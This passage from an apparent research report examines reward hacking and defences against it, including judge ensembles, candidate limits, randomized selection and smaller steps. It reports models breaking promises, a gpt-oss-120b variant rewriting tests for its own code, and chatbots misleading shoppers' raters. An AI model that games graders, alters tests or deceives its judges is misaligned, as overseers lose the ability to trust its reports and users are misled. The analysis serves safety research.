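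The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it learned from any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest, while learning that leadership wants honesty had almost no effect.

Training that teaches models to cheat increased this tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that rewrote the tests for its own code. In the comparison of programming styles, the original model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

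The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The study also included no model trained on approval with a one-step horizon. Such training might have a similar effect, because an agent that learns its overseer's preferences gets more approval at any horizon.

### Which defences carry over from control

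Planners for robots often use the lowest of several value estimates, and a designer can likewise use the lowest approval from several judges. Suppose, in the example with drafts, that a second judge sees through nine out of ten of the misleading answers and that all judges rate every other answer correctly. The average true value of the submitted answer is then:

| Judges | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
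|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Two, with the second fooled by one misleading answer in ten | 7.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Any number, if half of the misleading answers fool them all and the rest fool only some | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Any number, all with the same blind spot | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The second judge allows about ten times as much search before the result becomes equally bad. Further judges help only if they catch different mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

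Judges who depend on the same information tend to miss the same errors. In the shopping study, each chatbot's immediate ratings came from about 100 people, yet the averages did not show which chatbot was misleading them. None of these people could see the products' features, so adding more raters would not have helped. A penalty for disagreement among raters would also fail if they all believed the false claim. Language models used as judges may also share a preference for fluent writing. Gui and colleagues cite a study in which fluent mathematical steps could still score highly after being altered to be wrong.

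Considering fewer candidates helps even when all judges share a blind spot, but someone has to choose the number. Gui and colleagues check the true quality of the top-ranked answers on half of a task's problems, use the result to set a limit if needed, and test that limit on the other half. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses HedgeTune to find the number of candidates at which true reward peaks. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are correct. They assume the scores form two overlapping normal distributions and that the higher one contains the correct answers, which fails if the judge generally prefers wrong answers. A limit based on 256 candidates also doesn't establish that 10,000 would be safe.

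The closest equivalent in training is to limit how far the agent's behavior can move from what it was before. Farquhar and colleagues object that the amount of change is not directly related to how dangerous the new behavior is. They add that if the overseer does not notice the hack, designers cannot easily tell how strict to make the limit.

A designer can also choose at random among the high-scoring answers instead of taking the top one. In the example, a random choice from the top 21 percent has an average true value of 7.7, higher than the best result from choosing the top draft, but every answer in the top 1 percent is misleading. Yu and colleagues found that choosing steps at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, raised the rate of keeping a usable partial solution by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action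 Models* found only a modest benefit for robot models, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

Smaller steps limit how much harm one overrated action can do, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that nobody knows how small a step would have to be to be safe for very capable systems. Smaller steps also require more forecasts, each made further from the final result. If a verifier has a 95 percent chance of keeping a usable partial solution at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that a usable solution survives ten steps is only about 60 percent.

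Yu and colleagues also tried finishing each partial solution once and having the same verifier score the complete version. When they used this score alone, they kept a usable partial solution more often in all four settings, by 1.7 to 6.0 points. As in the shopping study, a judgment made after seeing more of the result was more accurate, but it gives the agent a reason to influence how the rest of the task turns out.
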